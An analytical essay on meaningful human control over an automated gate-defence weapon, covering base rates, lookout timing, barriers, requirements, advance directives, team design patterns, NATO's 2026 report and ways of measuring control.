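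Suppose the developers trained the software on simulated approaches, half of which were attacks, and its ratings were accurate for those simulations. A rating of 61 percent then means that the vehicle's behaviour is 61/39, or about 1.6, times as common among attackers as among innocent drivers. If only one vehicle in 1,000 at the real gate is attacking, the odds of an attack start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1.6 to 999, a probability of roughly 1 in 640. Even a rating of 99 percent would mean a probability of only about 9 percent.

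This reverses the advice from counting lives. A vehicle at this gate would need a rating of about 98 percent to have a true probability of 1/21. A commander who took the ratings literally and set the weapon to fire at any rating above 5 percent would kill far more people than the weapon saved.

The right correction changes from day to day. If intelligence staff have warned of a lorry bomb, the chance that any given lorry is attacking might be 1 in 20, and a rating of 61 percent would then mean about an 8 percent chance of attack. A lookout who has heard the warning can allow for it, but software that assumes a fixed base rate can't. People often neglect base rates too, so the lookout would need to know how the developers produced the rating.

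A rating can also mislead in ways that adjusting for base rates will not fix. The philosopher Kate Devitt describes a sensor that reports 95 percent confidence that an object is an enemy truck. That figure reflects how well the object fits the model, which may have little to do with what is on the road. In fog, the software might classify every vehicle as a truck, and the enemy might put out cardboard wheels to fool it.

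### How much control the lookout has

Boardman and Butcher's six dimensions help identify the lookout's difficulties. The lookout's freedom of choice is narrow, because the only options are to confirm the threat or not, with no way to warn the driver or block the road. The lookout's ability to affect the system depends on the rating. It is considerable between 5 and 70 percent, but above 70 percent the weapon fires without waiting for confirmation.

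Time ran out in the episode in which 20 people died. The outcome also depended on the default someone had chosen for the weapon, which was to hold fire if no answer came. That default protects civilians when a lookout is slow to answer but leaves the base exposed, whereas firing by default would do the reverse.

In the episode with the civilian driver, the lookout answered in time, so the problem was probably a lack of understanding. The lookout may not have seen the car clearly or known that people use that road to reach a market. The lookout also may not have known what the 61 percent was based on, or that the software overrates vehicles that brake late. Automation bias could also explain the error, but the lookout could equally have looked carefully and made an honest mistake. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator would have to find out what was on the screen and what the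 lookout knew.

A second lookout would therefore be a poor remedy for both episodes. It might help with lateness if the two lookouts divided the vehicles between them. But if both saw the same blurred image and the same number, they would probably reach the same judgment about the civilian driver.

### Changing the gate

Suppose the sensors detect a vehicle 400 metres away, travelling at 60 km/h, and the weapon must stop it at least 100 metres from the gate. The vehicle covers those 300 metres in 18 seconds. If the software and the weapon need 6 of those seconds, the lookout has 12.

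One remedy for lateness is to warn the lookout earlier. Detecting the vehicle 200 metres further out would add 12 seconds, doubling the lookout's time. But a vehicle 600 metres away is harder to see, so some of the extra time would pass before the lookout could learn anything useful.

Concrete blocks that force drivers to weave between them at 20 km/h would do more. A vehicle would then take 54 seconds to cover the same 300 metres, leaving the lookout 48 seconds. The base would not need better software, and the lookout would be watching a slower vehicle at closer range.

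A barrier across the road also produces evidence. Suppose 80 percent of attackers would crash through it but only one innocent driver in 10,000 would, perhaps because of failed brakes. Crashing through is then 8,000 times as common among attackers. Even if only one vehicle in 1,000 is attacking, about 89 percent of those that break the barrier will be attackers, compared with the software's 61 percent. The figures are invented, but the difference has a real basis, because innocent people have many reasons to drive towards a base and very few to drive through a barrier.

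An attacker might set off the bomb in the queue at the barrier, where civilians may be waiting. The base can reduce this danger by placing the barrier away from houses and keeping the queue short, but it should include the risk to people in the queue when it compares designs.

Non-lethal measures make mistakes less harmful. The base can use a flashing light, a siren or a recorded warning at almost any rating, because an innocent driver who stops loses only a minute. The driver's response also gives the lookout more evidence, although some people will panic or fail to understand the warning. Tyre spikes can cause a crash, so the base needs stronger grounds to use them than to sound a siren, but they are much less likely to kill than gunfire. None of these measures will stop every attacker, so the base may still need the weapon.

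The commander could set limits on the weapon before any vehicle appears, such as confining automatic fire to vehicles that have broken the barrier or switching it off on market days. Closing the road at night would remove most innocent traffic, so a vehicle on it would be more suspicious, but an ambulance might still use it. Limits may also become unsuitable within days, so someone needs a reason to check them and the authority to change them.

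Training is worthwhile, but it has a limited effect on either failure. Lookouts can learn how the ratings work and practise with realistic vehicles, but practice will not give them 12 seconds instead of 2. Training can also cause mistakes. If an instructor keeps describing the attack that killed 20 people, lookouts will probably confirm faster and confirm some innocent drivers as a result.

I don't expect any one of these to be enough, but a base could combine concrete blocks, a warning and a barrier, then use the weapon only against vehicles that break through. The lookout would have more time and better evidence, and the weapon would rarely point at an innocent driver. Most of the conflict between control and performance in the scenario comes from asking one person to decide everything in a few seconds with only a gun.

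### Requirements with blanks in them

Boardman and McNeish try to turn the six dimensions into requirements that engineers can build to and test. For example, a system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the system, predict what the system will do, make a decision and carry it out. Other requirements are "[sufficient functionality]" to influence the system and a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of events. Each project has to fill in the bracketed values from its own analysis.

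Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as something unambiguous and testable or measurable. The examples do not meet that definition until somebody replaces phrases such as "sufficient time", which nobody can test, with measurable terms. For the gate, a project might require that the lookout has at least 20 seconds after an alert and that trained lookouts answer in time in at least 98 of 100 drills, including drills at night and in rain. Engineers can build to that rule, and testers can check whether a system meets it.

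The figure of 98 also needs a justification. Counting lives suggests it if the base wants to consult a lookout about vehicles rated up to 70 percent, but only if the lookout is always right. The law also requires the lookout to be able to resolve the doubt about the driver, not just respond quickly. A project team under pressure to finish might choose whatever value its system already meets, so the method works best if someone outside the team has to approve the values.

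Two of the examples deal with prior control. Under the first, the system must let a trained person restrict its effects, for instance through "one or more" limits on time, area or behaviour. A system that offered only a time limit could satisfy this, even if the main danger came from where it operated. Under the second, the system must give people enough information about the situation they can expect while it acts without supervision. This is more demanding, because a planner can enter an area and a time limit without knowing who will be there, so setting those limits is not enough to make an informed choice.

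Boardman and McNeish also warn that real-time supervision is sometimes impossible because the enemy jams the radio, the machines outnumber the people available, or events move too fast. Prior control may then be the only kind left, which they consider meaningful only if people have already allowed for the moral and legal contingencies. At the gate, that would include deciding what the weapon should do about an ambulance, a school bus or a driver who has fainted.

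### Control from design to debriefing

The requirements describe what the technology must make possible, but they cannot ensure that a unit uses it well. Boardman and McNeish therefore spread control over the whole life of a system, from law and policy through design, testing, training and use to debriefing. They present this as a cycle, because what a unit learns from using the system should change its design.

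The 70 percent limit shows why. Policy officials decide whether a weapon may ever fire at vehicles by itself. Developers choose the training data, which determine what "70 percent" means. Testers find out how the software behaves in fog, and lawyers review the weapon. Trainers explain the rating to lookouts, and a commander then sets the limit for a particular road. By the time the lookout hears an alert, at least six people or groups have affected the outcome, most of them without knowing anything about this gate.

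Boardman and McNeish borrow a grid from Verdiesen and colleagues that helps check for gaps. It has three layers (governance, people and organisations, and technology), each divided into before, during and after deployment. A base might do well in most of the nine cells and still have nothing under "technology, after deployment". In that case nobody would use the records from the civilian's death to correct the software.

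Correcting the system can create new problems. If engineers retrain the software after the death, lookouts will no longer know how it behaves, and the old test results may not apply. Connecting it to another sensor or a second weapon raises the same problem, because people can control each part and still lose control of the combination. Boardman and McNeish call for reassessment in such cases, but they list doing it quickly during an operation as an unsolved problem. After a small change, a commander could at least go back to asking the lookout about every vehicle until the unit has repeated its drills.

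Spreading control across the six groups makes it harder to say who is responsible, because each group can blame the other five. Boardman and McNeish ask for clear lines of accountability and for ways to report a loss of control. Such reporting would help only if a lookout could report being rushed without being blamed for slowness.

### Directives written in advance

Devitt's advance control directives would put much of this into a single document that a commander signs before an autonomous system begins operating. The suggested contents include the system's abilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the legal framework, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, safety procedures, recovery of damaged systems, and the records the system must keep.

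The most useful part of the proposal may be the preparation, in which a commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience. They would slow down fast events to discuss each decision, and speed up slow ones to avoid losing interest. At the gate, they could stretch an 18-second approach over half an hour, pause when the vehicle passed the first concrete block, and discuss what they knew about the driver. Their decisions would then bind the weapon when there was no time to consult them.

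Devitt admits that patients' instructions about future care, the model for these directives, have a poor record. Extensive evidence shows that such instructions are not linked to the outcomes that matter, partly because circumstances near the end of life change fast and people find it very hard to discuss every possibility. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised.

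That reply is only partly reassuring. A machine that cannot depart from its instructions will follow them even when they turn out to be wrong. A doctor or relative who reads a patient's directive can notice that it does not fit the case, but nobody at the gate does this once the weapon is firing by itself. Directives therefore suit narrow tasks with few surprises. Devitt's less controversial examples are robots that search for trapped miners, smart torpedoes sent against a ship, and automatic defences against cyberattacks.

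Commanders' attitudes to risk are another difficulty, because a bold commander and a cautious one might write very different directives for the same road. That is reasonable if the risk is losing a drone, but not if it sets the confidence threshold for the weapon to treat a driver as an attacker. The driver's legal protection should not depend on which commander is on duty, so a directive for the gate should leave that threshold to a higher authority.

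Directives also have to cover inaction. Devitt gives the example of an autonomous vessel that passes people stranded at sea. Directives should likewise include the rule that the weapon holds fire when the lookout is silent, so that if 20 people die because of that rule, the commander will have chosen it knowingly.

### A design method based on sharing tasks

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose a way to find such problems before anyone writes a requirement. Designers first study the technology, the setting and the moral risks, using stories about both normal days and what could go wrong. Soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians look for the points in each story where values conflict. The team then designs a division of work, tests it in a laboratory and repeats the process using what it has learned.

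Van Diggelen and colleagues describe ways of dividing work using "team design patterns", simple diagrams of which tasks go to people and which to machines. In one of their examples, a drone is surveying an area at low altitude when civilians appear. A person watching the feed could decide whether to keep the drone low for a better search or send it higher to protect people's privacy. Alternatively, someone could forbid low flight over civilians before the mission begins, so the drone only has to carry out the decision. Another pattern combines the two: people set limits early, and a person can still adjust them at the last moment. The researchers think this combination will typically be best, because late adjustments can make up for what the early planners did not know.

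In another pattern, the machine identifies a decision as morally sensitive and hands it to a person. The gate system also refers some decisions to a person, the lookout, but it does so when its threat assessment is uncertain, whatever is at stake. It would shoot a minibus rated at 71 percent without requesting approval, yet request approval for a lorry rated at 10 percent with only a driver inside. A better rule would depend on both the rating and how many people might be in the vehicle.

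The method also lets designers exclude a system from settings it can't handle. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest, for example, allowing armed ground robots on open battlefields but not in towns. They call the set of acceptable conditions a "moral operational design domain". For some systems, no conditions may be acceptable, which amounts to a ban. For the automatic mode at the gate, the domain might be a closed road with a barrier across it.

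A week after the virtual-reality mission with robot dogs, the eight soldiers returned for a workshop about values. One wanted care to come before speed in every case. When asked about balancing the safety of citizens against that of the troops, another said that soldiers who wanted to avoid risk "might better have stayed at home". The soldiers also noticed that a robot with its camera 70 centimetres off the ground could miss victims whom a standing person would see, a problem that an engineer working from a list of requirements could easily have overlooked.

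The trial covered only the first round of design. It produced new requirements, such as showing soldiers where the robots are, but no second trial tested whether they helped. The method's results also depend on who attends the workshop. Eight soldiers may put civilians first when they discuss a rescue but feel differently about a vehicle speeding towards their own base. People who drive past the base every day would add a perspective that neither soldiers nor designers can supply.

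### NATO's 2026 report

The second NATO group, HFM-330, whose work Boardman and McNeish drew on, has since finished its own report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*. The report, from NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), is dated December 2025, and GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* gives its release date as 14 January 2026.

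The report classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several) and whether it is direct or indirect. The lookout's confirmation is direct control by one person in real time. The 70 percent limit is control exercised beforehand by several people. Classifying the gate's controls this way shows that the scenario contains much more detail about the lookout than about everyone else.

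Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* describes meaningful human control as part of a complex system of people and technology, not an attribute that a machine has or lacks. The report sets out 17 approaches to achieving it and a "bowtie" model that links different levels of that system. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), including Boardman, had already presented the model in a book chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. They aim for a balance between people and AI that considers society and the environment as well as the machine's immediate users.

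For the gate, thinking at several levels would draw attention to things the lookout can't influence, such as why a public road runs so close to the base or whether local drivers know what the warning light means. Those may matter more than the design of the screen. But such a broad model can't supply the missing numbers, and a project team must still decide which of the 17 approaches to use and when it has done enough. Calvert (2025), a transport researcher, likewise finds that the guidelines for applying meaningful human control still aren't explicit enough.

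### Measuring control

A NATO STO symposium called for robust measures of meaningful human control. Without them, a force can't tell whether a design gives people more of that control. Van der Waa and colleagues made an early attempt to measure it in a triage simulation with ambulance nurses, which compared three team designs that gave the software agent different amounts of autonomy.

In the most cautious design, the agent learned from people's decisions in similar cases and gave advice, while the nurse decided about every patient. Van der Waa and colleagues write that people feel in complete control under this arrangement, but that the advice may bias them without their knowing it and the agent does not reduce their workload. The other designs involved the nurse less directly in moral decisions.

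The nurses felt less in control when consequences came late. This is a concern for prior control, because a person who sets limits in advance may not see their effects for weeks. A commander who set the limit at the gate in spring and heard about a death in autumn might feel little responsibility for it. Regular reports on what the weapon did under each commander's settings could shorten the delay.

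The experiment was exploratory and focused on how much control the nurses felt they had. We cannot tell from it which design led to the best decisions about patients, or whether the control the nurses felt matched their real influence.

Understanding is easier to check than control as a whole. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) used a quiz in an experiment where people directed a software agent in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants had to predict, for example, whether the agent would choose a distant cluster of targets over a single one nearby, and whether it would leave its route to identify targets along the way. Each question has a right answer, so the score measures whether people can predict the agent rather than whether they believe they can. The quiz covers one of Boardman and Butcher's dimensions well, but someone could get full marks and still lack the time or authority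 to intervene.

Instructors could quiz the lookout on which of two vehicles the software would rate higher, or how its ratings change in fog. They would need drills to test how well and how quickly the lookout judges those ratings. In a drill, they could send harmless vehicles and mock attackers towards the gate and deliberately give some of them wrong ratings. They would count how many wrong ratings the lookout corrects, how many right ones the lookout rejects, and how often the lookout answers too late. Repeating the drills with a longer approach or a different screen would show which change helps most.

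Measuring reliably how often lookouts answer late takes many drills. If they answered on time in 20 drills out of 20, the true rate of late answers could still easily be one in ten. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in fifty, a base would need about 150 drills in a row without a late answer. Lookouts are also likely to be more alert when they know they are in a drill than when they are six hours into a quiet night, so some drills should be unannounced.
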